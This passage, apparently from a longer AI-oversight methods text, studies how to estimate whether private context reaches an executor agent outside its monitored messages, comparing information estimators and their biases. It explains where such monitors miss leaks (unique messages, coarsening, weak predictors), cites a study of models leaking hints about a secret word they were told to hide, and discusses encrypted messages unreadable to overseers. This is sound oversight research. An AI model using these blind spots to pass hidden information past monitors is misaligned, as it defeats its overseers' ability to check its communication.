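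Those encoders produce embeddings, here meaning one vector for a whole text. Embeddings are especially weak on numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions that each came with two answers differing only in a number. For example, a question about stakes over 15% came with one answer that mentioned a 20% stake and another that mentioned a 5% stake. The correct answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

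Yet a vector can retain most of the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which Deng and colleagues also tested, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. An embedding doesn't solve the problem of unique texts, because different texts still have different vectors. To get values that repeat, an analyst has to group nearby vectors, which can put texts that differ in key facts into the same group.

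### Coarsening the context or the action

Replacing a text by a simpler variable computed from it is called coarsening. Coarsening the context can only lower the CMI. Let f(C) be the simpler variable. Since C determines f(C), adding f(C) to C changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(C;A|M) = I(f(C);A|M) + I(C;A|M,f(C))

The last term is never negative, so I(f(C);A|M) ≤ I(C;A|M). The CMI is symmetric in C and A, so the same proof applies to a function of the action.

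A positive CMI between coarsened variables therefore implies a positive CMI between the full texts. If the recorded branch depends on the recorded release plan given the message, the full texts are also dependent given the message. But a CMI of zero between coarsened variables doesn't rule out dependence between the full texts. In the earlier two-bit example, where the message named only the file and the branch leaked, an analyst who recorded only the file as C would get a CMI of zero and miss the 0.53-bit leak.

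The proof requires an action's label to depend only on the action and possibly M and V, which the measurement already conditions on. Scoring actions as right or wrong, a common practice, can break this rule. Suppose an executor always commits to the main branch. It ignores the private context, so the CMI is zero. But if the analyst records whether the branch was *correct*, the label is "correct" exactly when the main agent's private plan called for main. With two equally likely plans, the label and the plan have 1 bit of mutual information, all of it introduced by the scoring. A language model that can see the private context while labeling actions can introduce the same error.

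### Coarsening the message

Coarsening the message can move the CMI in either direction. Take the two-bit context again, but let the message name both the file and the release branch, and let the executor follow it exactly. The bottleneck binds, so I(C;A|M) = 0. An analyst now sorts the messages by topic, meaning the file they concern, and records nothing else about them. Among messages on one topic, the executor commits to each branch half the time, and the private context predicts which:

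I(C;A|f(M)) = H(A|f(M)) − H(A|C,f(M)) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The branch seems to have travelled outside the message, although it was written in it.

Coarsening can also hide a real bypass. In the earlier XOR example, the receiver used the message to decide whether to follow a leaked bit or do the opposite. Ignoring the message reduced the CMI from 1 bit to zero.

The size of a false bypass has a limit. Apply the chain rule in both orders to the information that C and M together carry about A, given f(M):

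I(C,M;A|f(M)) = I(M;A|f(M)) + I(C;A|M)
I(C,M;A|f(M)) = I(C;A|f(M)) + I(M;A|C,f(M))

If C → M → A is the true chain, the last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line is never negative. So

I(C;A|f(M)) ≤ I(M;A|f(M))

The right-hand side equals I(M;A) − I(f(M);A), the information about the action lost by coarsening the message. In the example it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, so the false bypass is as large as it could be.

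Chu and Shen calculated a loss of the same form for a team whose agents exchange probability estimates instead of facts. If an order and a product each have one of two equally likely connector types, an agent that sees only one of them correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. Both agents' reports are accurate, but they omit the one bit that determines whether the two match. On a separate task with nine graded settings, the calculated loss and the measured penalty for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model differed by at most 0.020 nats. An experimenter who sets the probabilities can calculate this kind of loss in advance. That usually isn't possible with free text, but there is a one-sided check. If the full message predicts actions better than its label does, the label has lost information relevant to those actions.

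Swapping C and A in the proof gives a second bound, I(C;A|f(M)) ≤ I(C;M|f(M)). A simplified message f(M) therefore cannot create a false bypass if it keeps all the information M carries about C, even if it loses much of the information M carries about the action. When C is only the release branch, the analyst needs to keep only each message's information about the branch, including hints as well as explicit statements.

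The same problem arises with numerical data. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, warn that when three measurements form a chain, the outer two will generally look dependent even after conditioning on the middle one if it is available only as a category. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study tests that sort the conditioning variable into bins and shuffle the data within each bin. These tests check for independence given the bin, which approximates independence given the variable's exact value when the distribution of C or of A barely changes with that value within a bin.

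Nearby values of a numerical measurement tend to have similar effects, but similar messages often don't. "Commit to release-2" and "commit to release-3" are nearly the same text and should have nearly the same embedding, but they call for different actions. If an analyst puts them in the same bin, an executor that obeys its messages will appear to have another source of information.

### Long messages nearly identify their contexts

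Keeping the exact message avoids false bypasses, but it runs into the central obstacle for language, which is the bound on the CMI by H(C|M):

I(C;A|M) = H(C|M) − H(C|A,M) ≤ H(C|M)

H(C|M) can be small even if the message quotes nothing from the context, because a long message gives away its source through many small hints. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and each token of a 100-token message favours the first by 0.1 nats, which means the token is about 10% more probable under the first context than under the second. No single token would attract a reader's notice. Together they favour the first context by 10 nats, or odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. The second context has a probability of about 0.000045, and the remaining uncertainty is

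H(C|M=m) ≈ 0.0007 bits

For this message, an analyst has less than 0.001 bits to find, however leaky the system is.

Real tokens don't all favour the same context, so if 0.1 nats is only the average per token, some messages will be ambiguous and a few will favour the wrong context. A normal approximation, in which the variance of the total log odds is twice its mean, puts the average H(C|M) at about 0.05 bits for 100 tokens. That is far more than 0.0007 bits but only a twentieth of the original bit, and most of it comes from a small minority of messages. The average falls to about 0.003 bits at 200 tokens, and to a few trillionths of a bit at 1,000 tokens, the low end of the range for Anthropic's subagents.

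More data can't solve this, because the true CMI is that small. The limit applies to an ideal reader who knows exactly how the sender writes in each context, but a real receiver may understand much less of the message. An experimenter can avoid this problem by rerunning the receiver with the same message and a different private context, since the message then no longer indicates which context is in place.

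Messages reveal the most about the context when they consist of a model's internal states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt from a model's hidden states one token at a time, by trying candidate tokens until one produces the matching state. Ordinary text identifies the prompt less exactly, because different prompts can lead to the same words. But C is often only one attribute of the context, and a reader can identify an attribute without recovering the prompt.

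### Messages that hint at contexts they don't mention

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether texts contain such hints when the sender isn't trying to include them. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. The same model then read two stories with different secrets and had to choose which one had been written with a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, they told the model writing the story to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. They also asked five of the seven models for short jokes.

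| Correct choices | Story, "don't reveal" | Story, "actively hide" | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 50.0% |

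No story contained its secret word, but there were hints in the subject matter. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Scores well below 50% are also evidence of dependence, because anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse the guesses. Measured in bits, the most detectable stories in the table are the ones GPT-5.4 wrote when it was trying hardest to hide the word. A success rate of 79.3% implies at least 0.26 bits about which story had which secret, and a rate of 8.8% implies at least 0.57. A better reader might find more. For example, Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 77.6% of the time.

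The figures are less certain than 420 comparisons per model would normally make them. The comparisons use every pair of the same 15 stories, in both orders and with each word as the target, so a few unusual stories can affect many of them. With 15 randomly drawn nouns instead, the four leading models scored between 60.0% and 69.5%, lower but still above chance.

Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes because the models tended to repeat stock jokes. Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four it wrote a joke about a library, which it also wrote every time it had no secret. A reader who knew this could tell from the atom joke that there was a secret, though not easily which one. The guesser's score of about 50% therefore doesn't prove that the jokes contained no information about the prompt.

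Format mattered as well as length. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly. A coding agent's terse report may therefore contain fewer unintended hints than a story. But the writers in this experiment were trying to conceal one word, whereas an agent's message is supposed to convey something about its context. When Holtzman and West dropped the secrecy instruction, four of the five main models scored between 97% and 100%.

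Hints also complicate parsing messages into the facts they state. If the receiver responds to a hint that the parser ignored, the hint's information will falsely appear to have bypassed the message.

### An encoding for a coding task

The safest solution is to simplify the message before the receiver reads it, so that the simplified version is the actual message. Chu and Shen did this in their factual exchanges. The sender selected facts by their identifiers, and a relay program copied the values into a fixed form such as "E017=1". Because the sender had no control over the wording, it had little room to add hints.

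For the main agent and the executor, the variables could be as follows:

- C is the buggy file and the release branch. The experimenter draws each at random from four options, writes both into the main agent's records, and keeps the rest of those records the same. That makes 16 equally likely contexts, or 4 bits.
- M is a single field, "file=3" or "branch=2". The main agent chooses which field to send, and a relay program writes it. The analyst records the exact string that the executor receives.
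- V is the task prompt and the starting state of the repository, which stay the same in every episode. The executor has its own random seed.
- A is the file edited and the branch committed to, taken from the tool log, with an extra category for anything else.

If the main agent always sends the file, H(C|M) is 2 bits, so a leak of up to 2 bits could appear. Suppose the executor always edits the file named in the message, commits to the right branch 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. Then H(A|M) is 2 bits, H(A|C,M) is 0.63 bits, and the CMI is 1.37 bits. If the message contained both the file and the branch, H(C|M) and the CMI would be zero, so the design requires a message that leaves out some of the private context.

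Replacing free-text messages with a fixed form changes the system being tested. A positive result means that information reaches the executor by some route other than the message, such as a shared file or tool state, and that route probably exists in the free-text version too. A result of zero applies only to the file and the branch. To look for other leaks, the experimenter would have to vary other parts of the main agent's records and keep the full text of the executor's edits, in case a private detail appears there.

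## Estimating the dependence from logged episodes

The simplest data for estimating I(C;A|M) is a log of N episodes, each a triple of context, message and action. Nobody has to rerun the agents or look inside them. The difficulty is that most messages in such a log occur only once or a few times, and each estimator has its own way of coping with that. Some then tend to report a bypass that doesn't exist, and others a zero that isn't there. (If the receiver has its own view V, the formulas below treat M and V together as the message.)

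### Counting

The plug-in estimator replaces true probabilities with observed frequencies. The analyst groups the episodes by message, makes a table of contexts against actions for each message, computes the mutual information in each table, and averages the results, weighting each message by its share of the episodes.

This estimate tends to be too high, because a small sample looks more orderly than the process behind it. Toss a fair coin twice. Half the time both tosses agree and the estimated entropy is 0 bits, and otherwise it is 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 when the truth is 1. In general, after n samples, the plug-in entropy of a variable with K possible values falls short by about (K−1)/(2n) nats. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) applies this to H(C) + H(A) − H(C,A), which is the mutual information. With r contexts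 and s actions, the error is

−(r−1)/(2n) − (s−1)/(2n) + (rs−1)/(2n) = (r−1)(s−1)/(2n)

The joint entropy falls short by the most because the joint table has the most cells, and subtracting it pushes the estimate up. For the CMI, n is the number of episodes that share one message, and that message's weight in the average is n/N. The n cancels, so every message adds the same amount:

bias ≈ |M|(|C|−1)(|A|−1) / (2N) nats

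With 50 messages, 10 contexts and 5 actions, the bias is 900/N nats. Reducing it to 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) takes 90,000 episodes, or 1,800 per message.

The formula should use the numbers of contexts and actions that can occur with a given message. In the coding task with four files and four branches, a message that names the file leaves four possible contexts, one per branch. If the executor always edits the named file, there are also four possible actions. The bias is then 4·3·3/(2N), or 18/N nats, and 1,800 episodes are enough to reduce it to 0.01 nats. Using the full totals of 16 contexts and 17 actions would raise the estimate to 48,000 episodes.

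*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), which uses a plug-in CMI as a training signal, treats the upward bias as an advantage because it makes the estimate conservative in large samples. Estimators that depend on a trained auxiliary model, by contrast, may miss dependence if training goes badly. An overseer would also usually prefer a false alarm to a missed leak. But the bias is downward if the action copies a leaked fact exactly. Only r cells of the joint table then fill up, and the same arithmetic gives an error of −(r−1)/(2n). This does little harm because such a strong leak is easy to see.

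Messages that never repeat are a much worse problem, because they make the estimate exactly zero for any system, as in the earlier example of 1,000 unique messages. If every message occurs twice, a message contributes 1 bit when its two episodes differ in both context and action, and nothing otherwise. With 10 equally likely contexts and 5 equally likely actions, all independent, that happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8, so the average estimate is 0.72 bits. The average estimate for this system, whose true value is 0 bits, is therefore 0 bits with one episode per message, 0.72 with two, and 0.014 with 1,800.

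### Corrections, and where they stop working

The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, subtracts the bias given by the formula from the estimate. It works well when the tables are reasonably full. In the example with 50 messages, 9,000 episodes give a bias of 0.1 nats but random variation of only about 0.003 nats. If contexts and actions are evenly spread, subtracting the bias should leave an error of around 0.01 nats, which would take about ten times as many episodes to reach without the correction. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applies the correction to pairs of single tokens across a large collection of documents, a suitable use because individual tokens recur constantly.

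*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) surveys several other corrections for sparser data. Grassberger's correction, like Miller's, comes from a series expansion of the bias. Chao and Shen estimate how much of the total probability the observed values cover and adjust for the rest. Paninski searches a family of simple estimators for the one with the smallest upper bound on worst-case error.

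These methods disagree most when samples are small and values seldom repeat, which is when an analyst most needs them. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied four corrections to the same tables of counts. When values repeated often, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. When values seldom repeated, it averaged 3.739 bits and drove some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The other corrections also failed there, but the paper describes their failure as silent because their results still looked plausible. In *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021), most earlier estimates of mutual information on one dataset rose as the sample shrank, while the paper's own estimate fell to zero.

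An estimator can do better if it assumes something about the data. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) deals with one variable that has many values, few of them seen twice, and another that has only a few values, much like texts and tool choices. The method assumes a typical amount by which the distribution of the small variable shifts from one value of the large variable to another, and estimates that amount from the few repeats. The paper reports very low bias even with so few repeats, but the method does need some. If no message recurs, the only option is to assume that similar messages have similar effects.

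### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators make that assumption directly. Stefan Frenzel and Bernd Pompe proposed one for CMI in 2007, and Jakob Runge built a test of conditional independence on it in 2018. The contexts, messages and actions must first become vectors, for example embeddings. Then, for each episode:

1. Find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where two episodes are near each other only if their contexts, messages and actions are all near.
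2. Within that distance, count the episodes with similar messages (n_M), those with similar messages and contexts (n_CM), and those with similar messages and actions (n_AM).
3. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(n_M) − ψ(n_CM) − ψ(n_AM), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large counts.

The estimate, in nats, is the average of the episodes' individual contributions, each calculated by comparing counts of similar episodes. Suppose 100 episodes have messages similar to a given episode's, and of these, 20 also have similar contexts and 20 have similar actions. If context and action were unrelated, about 4 of the 100 should be similar in both ways. If 10 are, the given episode contributes roughly ln(10/4), or 0.92 nats.

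With high-dimensional messages, the method's estimate drifts towards zero. Messages that differ in many small ways are all far apart, so the distance to the k-th neighbour is large and comes almost entirely from the message. Every context and every action lies within that distance, so all four counts are close to k and the terms cancel.

In simulations where the true conditional mutual information was known, *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) found that a standard nearest-neighbour estimator was accurate when the conditioning variable had one dimension but gave no reasonable estimates beyond about five. This happened even when the extra dimensions were noise unrelated to the other variables. At 20 dimensions, raising the sample from 5,000 to 50,000 made no difference.

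Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain why more data helps so little in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If a variable ranges over a width L in each of K dimensions, and its distribution has features of width l, the number of samples must be much larger than (L/l)ᴷ. With only two distinguishable levels per dimension, 20 dimensions require more than a million samples, and text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

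For natural-language messages, a nearest-neighbour estimate on embeddings can also err in the opposite direction. Two commands that differ only in a release number are near neighbours, and treating them as the same message creates a false bypass, as coarsening does. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and its value does not show which error is larger.

### Classifiers that separate real episodes from shuffled ones

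A trained model can learn which differences between messages matter, instead of relying on a fixed distance. Mukherjee and colleagues use a classifier for this. Their basic tool estimates ordinary mutual information, and they get the CMI by subtraction:

I(C;A|M) = I(C;A,M) − I(C;M)

The first term comes from these steps:

1. Label the real episodes 1. Make a second set in which each message and action keep each other's company but get a context from some other episode, and label these 0.
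2. Train a neural network on part of the data to tell the two sets apart.
3. On the remaining data, turn the network's probability γ that an episode is real into the odds γ/(1−γ). With equal numbers of each kind, a perfect classifier's odds equal the ratio p(c,a,m) / [p(c) p(a,m)], which is what the mutual information averages. Clip extreme probabilities so that no single episode dominates.
4. Take the average log odds over real episodes and subtract the log of the average odds over shuffled ones.

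The analyst then repeats the steps without the actions to get I(C;M), subtracts, and averages over several random splits of the data.

A direct estimate would need episodes in which the action depends on the message but not otherwise on the context. Shuffling actions across the whole log would not produce them, because it would also break the link between actions and messages. Subtraction needs no such episodes, and Mukherjee and colleagues found it more accurate than replacing each action with one from an episode with a similar message, or with one from a generative model trained to produce actions from messages.

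The CCMI estimator was tested with one-dimensional variables in place of C and A. When the relations were linear, it gave reasonable estimates with a 100-dimensional conditioning variable and 20,000 samples. When the relations were non-linear, it tracked the true value up to 20 dimensions and became inaccurate above that, although its estimates for dependent data were still distinguishable from zero at 200. A further test used 100 dimensions and 5,000 samples per dataset, and classified a dataset as dependent whenever the estimate exceeded zero. Of the datasets classified as dependent, 84% were in fact dependent, and the test detected 86% of all dependent datasets.

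This subtraction is harder to do accurately on agent logs than on the simulations, because a message in the logs usually reveals a lot about the sender's context. Suppose there are 16 equally likely contexts, so the context carries 4 bits, and the message reveals 3.9 of those bits. The CMI can then be at most 0.1 bits, while both terms of the subtraction are close to 4 bits, so a 3% error in either term is larger than the largest possible CMI. By the chain rule, the CMI also equals I(C,M;A) − I(M;A), for which the analyst shuffles the actions. Both of these terms are at most H(A), which is small when the receiver chooses among a few tools, so this version is safer in that case.

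### Why a difference of two lower bounds is not a bound

The last step of the classifier method is an instance of the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For real episodes with distribution p, shuffled ones with distribution q, and any scoring function T,

D(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T] − ln E_q[e^T]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two sides are equal when T is the true log ratio of p to q. MINE, a neural estimator from 2018, trains a network to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Mukherjee and colleagues found a variant of it unstable, with estimates that suddenly turned negative in high dimensions. SMILE, a later version, clips the scores to make it steadier.

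Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE set the network a matching task. Given one context and a batch of B actions, it has to score the action that really went with that context above the others. Each context contributes

ln [ e^T(true pair) / average of e^T over the batch ]

The true pair is part of the batch, so the estimate can't exceed ln B nats, however strong the dependence is. With 128 actions in a batch, the limit is 7 bits.

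Each of these methods is meant to give a lower bound on one mutual information, but the difference between two such bounds is not necessarily a lower bound on the CMI. Underestimating I(C,M;A) lowers the estimated CMI, and underestimating I(M;A) raises it. In the earlier two-bit example, I(C,M;A) is 1.53 bits and I(M;A) is 1 bit. If training produces bounds of 1.0 and 1.0, the estimated CMI is 0 and misses the 0.53-bit leak about the branch. If the leak is closed, both true values are 1 bit, and bounds of 0.95 and 0.6 would falsely suggest a bypass of 0.35 bits. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that their classifier's estimate of a mutual information is, with high probability, no more than slightly above the true value. This guarantee applies to each term separately but not to their difference.

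Avoiding the subtraction doesn't restore the bound either. If a generative model g supplies the actions for comparison, the method estimates I(C;A|M) plus the average divergence between the true p(a|m) and g(a|m). A generator that imitates the receiver badly will make the actions seem to depend on the private context even after conditioning on the message, when they don't, unless the analyst estimates that divergence and subtracts it.

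### The logarithmic limit

McAllester and Stratos proved in 2020 that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution grows at most in proportion to ln N, where N is the sample size, so no method can guarantee a large value from a small sample.

Suppose a log of 1,000 texts contains no repeats. A pool of 5 million equally likely texts would produce no repeats about nine times in ten, and a pool of astronomical size would do so nearly always. We can't tell the two pools apart from the log, so we can't guarantee an entropy much above log₂ of 5 million, or 22 bits, even if the true entropy is in the thousands. The same problem applies to the texts' mutual information with anything else. Doubling the sample roughly quadruples the size of the smallest credible pool, which adds only 2 bits to the entropy we can guarantee.

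*Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) tests estimators on synthetic sequences with a true mutual information of 50 nats. MINE returned 7.2 nats and a related lower-bound estimator returned 6.0. Both estimates are close to 6.9, the natural logarithm of the batch size of 1,024.

The ln N limit is only a minor obstacle when a bottleneck nearly binds. A leak of half a bit is far below ln N for any usable log, and so is the most that a receiver with eight tools can reveal in one action. The limit matters again if the analyst computes a small CMI by subtracting one large quantity, such as the information a whole context shares with a whole message, from another. However large the sample, a lower bound can't show that a bottleneck binds. That claim needs an upper bound on the CMI, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with a leak of any size.

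### The 2025 protocol for high-dimensional data

Neural estimators give a number whether or not they have learned anything. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a routine that can also report failure:

1. Train the network while tracking its estimate on held-out data, which rises at first and then falls as the network begins to memorise. Stop at the peak, and report the estimate from the training data at that moment. (They argue that the held-out value itself is usually too low.)
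2. Repeat with larger internal representations until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and estimate from each part separately.
4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they lie on a line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data. If they curve too much, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

The last two steps work with almost any estimator. If a plug-in CMI is 0.05 bits on the full log and averages 0.09 bits on the two halves, a line through these values reaches 0.01 bits at zero parts, so most of the apparent dependence was bias. The check can still miss a failure. When all messages are unique, the plug-in estimate is zero for every part, so the line is straight whatever the true dependence.

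One test used pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits, with all the dependence passing through 10 hidden variables. The routine estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a little low, from 16,384. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits on the same data. When the 4 bits were spread over 500 hidden variables, the routine's estimate was far too low even with about 100,000 samples. The routine's accuracy depends much more on the number of hidden variables that carry the dependence than on the length of the vectors.

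This is encouraging for agents, because a leak often concerns one fact, such as a branch name, in a long text. Pretraining also helped on photographs. Estimates made with a frozen pretrained image model settled quickly, at sample sizes where those from a network trained from scratch were still rising. A pretrained language model might do the same for messages, but Abdelaleem and colleagues did not test text.

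Weak dependence takes many samples to detect. In their simplified Gaussian model, the minimum number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden variables, divided by the information. With 10 hidden variables, the formula gives a minimum of 1 or 2 samples for 4 bits and about 3,300 for 0.01 bits. They regard the formula as optimistic. Their standard suite of 40 test problems has no case below 0.18 nats, so it provides no evidence about behaviour near zero.

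They also regard modest underestimation as a minor concern, because scientists mainly want to avoid reporting relationships that don't exist. But an overseer checking a message channel for leaks has more to fear from an estimate that is too low.

### Estimators made for text

Most neural estimators require continuous vectors, so analysts have to embed text before using them. Foresti and colleagues avoid this with INFO-SEDD, which works on tokens. It builds on discrete diffusion, a way to generate text in which a model learns to restore tokens that a random process has blanked out. To measure what one text reveals about another, the method compares how the model restores the second text when the first is visible and when it is blanked. Summing the differences over every degree of blanking gives the mutual information. One trained model covers any subset of the variables, so in principle it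 could estimate both I(C,M;A) and I(M;A).

In one of its best results, INFO-SEDD estimated 0.53 nats for sequences of 1,024 tokens when the true value was 0.5. Three competing methods all returned 0.00, which would have led an analyst to conclude that the sequences were independent. The experiment used a million samples.

INFO-SEDD is much less reliable near zero on real text. Foresti and colleagues paired news articles with their summaries and then scrambled a growing share of the pairs. With every pair scrambled, the true value is zero, but the two versions of INFO-SEDD returned 7.5 and 106.7 nats. Most of the older estimators were within a few hundredths of zero. With every pair intact, the two versions gave 603 and 361 nats. The researchers calculated that English text as long as these summaries has an entropy of about 256 to 303 nats, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of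 either variable. INFO-SEDD's estimates aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, so the logarithmic limit doesn't apply to them, but they can be far too high.

The method did far better when one variable was a simple label, which is closer to a receiver that picks a tool. On DNA sequences labelled human or worm, the better version returned 0.00 nats when the labels were randomised and 0.61 nats, out of a possible 0.69, when they were intact. One competitor, which had followed the trend well until then, returned −0.01 on the intact data. A zero from a single training run may only mean that the training failed. One way to check is to run the same estimator on a system with a planted leak of known size, such as an executor that commits to the right branch 90% of the time, and see whether it detects the leak.

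*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which studies the evaluation of generated text, compares ways to estimate mutual information and a version based on total variation, which is half the sum of |p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)| over all pairs. Averaged over messages, the total variation version is also zero exactly when the bottleneck binds, but it falls more slowly as a leak weakens. If the executor matches the release branch 90% of the time, the CMI is 0.53 bits and the total variation is 0.4. At 60%, the CMI drops to 0.03 bits, while the total variation is still 0.1, the difference between the 60% match rate and the 50% expected by chance. An analyst who worries that 0.03 looks negligible could report both.

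None of these tests measures conditional dependence on text with a known answer. For the CMI of real messages, their accuracy is an extrapolation.

### The gap between two predictors

The definition of CMI as the advantage of a better-informed predictor suggests a more direct method. One model learns to predict the action from the message, and another learns to predict it from the message and the context. Each model's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual action, over episodes held out from training both models. The CMI estimate is the first model's loss minus the second's.

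A model's average loss is the true conditional entropy plus its misfit, the average divergence between the true distribution and the model's predictions. So

loss from M = H(A|M) + D₁
loss from C and M = H(A|C,M) + D₂
gap = I(C;A|M) + D₁ − D₂

The misfits D₁ and D₂ are never negative. If the message-only predictor is weak, D₁ is large and the estimate can indicate a bypass that doesn't exist. A weak joint predictor makes D₂ large, which lowers the estimate and can obscure a real bypass.

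When messages are in natural language, D₁ is the main concern. Suppose the main agent writes "use the branch we cut after the login fix", and the executor, a capable model, works out which branch that is. The message determines the action, so the CMI is zero. A small message-only predictor trained on 2,000 episodes may never learn to resolve such phrases. If it doesn't, and two branches are equally likely, its loss stays at 1 bit. The joint predictor finds the branch name in the context and has almost no loss. The gap between the two losses is then close to 1 bit, even though the true CMI is zero.

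The estimate is likely to be too low when the context is long and the leak concerns a small detail. The joint predictor may miss the detail among thousands of tokens, leaving the gap near zero. It may also overfit the training data and do worse than the message-only predictor on new episodes. The gap is then negative, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong.

*Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) uses a difference of this kind between two entropies to estimate how much the upper or lower half of a printed word reveals about the word. The first entropy comes from word frequencies, and the second from the loss of a fine-tuned model that sees an image of the word with the other half hidden. Counting frequencies is fairly reliable, so nearly all the error is in the second term, and the estimate tends to be too low. With private contexts and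 messages, both terms depend on trained models, and the direction of the error is unknown.

Using the same pretrained model for both predictors, with the context field left blank for one, should make some of their errors cancel. The model should be at least as capable as the receiver, since otherwise the receiver may use information in the message that the predictors miss.

Scoring takes few episodes once the predictors are good. In the two-bit example with ideal predictors, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits across episodes, so 1,000 held-out episodes give a standard error of 0.03 bits. If the executor matches the branch only 60% of the time, the mean difference falls to 0.03 bits and the standard deviation to 0.29, so about 400 episodes put the mean two standard errors above zero. Most of the effort goes into training the predictors, and the standard errors don't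 include the error from a poor fit.

There is another way to look at misfit. Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) defined V-information, where V is a family of permitted predictors (not the receiver's view). They replace the entropy by the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve. John Hewitt and colleagues (2021) extended it to the conditional case, to measure what a neural network's internal representation offers beyond a baseline. In the notation used here, with 𝒱 for the family, it is

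I_𝒱(C→A|M) = H_𝒱(A|M) − H_𝒱(A|C,M)

This quantity is defined relative to a family of predictors, so the family's limits don't bias the estimate. The gap between two well-trained predictors from the family estimates the quantity, and only imperfect training and limited data can distort the result. The quantity is never negative if the family includes predictors that ignore the context.

Conditional V-information measures something different from the CMI. If the main agent encrypts the branch name in its message and the executor holds the key, the message determines the action, and the CMI is zero. But for predictors that can't decrypt the message, the context is still very useful, and the conditional V-information is 1 bit. An overseer might well want to know that such predictors can't read the message, but this isn't evidence of a second channel. Similarly, a conditional V-information of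 zero shows only that no predictor in the family gains from the context, and a more capable one might.

### Comparison of the estimators

| Method | Direction of error | Data needed | Fit for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in counts | Usually high, by about \|M\|(\|C\|−1)(\|A\|−1)/(2N) nats; exactly zero if no message repeats | Many episodes per message: 90,000 in all for 50 messages, 10 contexts, 5 actions and a bias of 0.01 nats | Good for fixed-form messages and parsed actions; useless for unique texts |
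| Corrected counts | Small if tables are fairly full; otherwise either way, sometimes without warning | Perhaps a tenth of the above, but messages must still repeat | As for plug-in counts |
| Nearest neighbours | Towards zero as dimension grows; high if near messages call for different actions | Grows exponentially with dimension; fails beyond about 5 | Poor with text embeddings |
| Classifier difference (CCMI) | Either way | 5,000 to 50,000 in simulations | Possible with a pretrained text model; weak when the message reveals most of the context |
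| Donsker–Varadhan and contrastive bounds | Usually low for one mutual information; either way for a difference | Grows exponentially with the information; more also for weak dependence | Possible if the dependence involves few hidden variables; untested on conditional text data |
| Discrete diffusion (INFO-SEDD) | Either way; well above zero on unrelated texts | 100,000 for DNA labels; a million for sequences of 1,024 tokens | Needs no embedding; best when the action is a simple label |
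| Gap between two predictors | High if the message-only predictor is weak; low if the joint predictor is weak | Hundreds to thousands of episodes for scoring, plus training data | Best of these for long messages, if the predictors read as well as the receiver |

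## Estimating the dependence from the models' token probabilities

The gap between two predictors misleads when the predictors read a message less well than the receiver does. If the receiver is a language model with accessible token probabilities, an analyst can avoid this by using the receiver itself as the predictor. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product over its tokens:

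p(a|c,m,v) = p(a₁|c,m,v) · p(a₂|a₁,c,m,v) · …

To compute the probability of an action, the analyst appends the action to the receiver's input and runs the model once over the result. The model doesn't generate anything, so the analyst can just as easily score an action the receiver never took, or the real action under a private context the sender never had.

That gives one of the two probabilities in the CMI's log ratio. No single call returns the other, p(a|m,v), because it is an average over the context posterior, the distribution of private contexts that could have produced the message:

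p(a|m,v) = Σ p(c|m,v) p(a|c,m,v)

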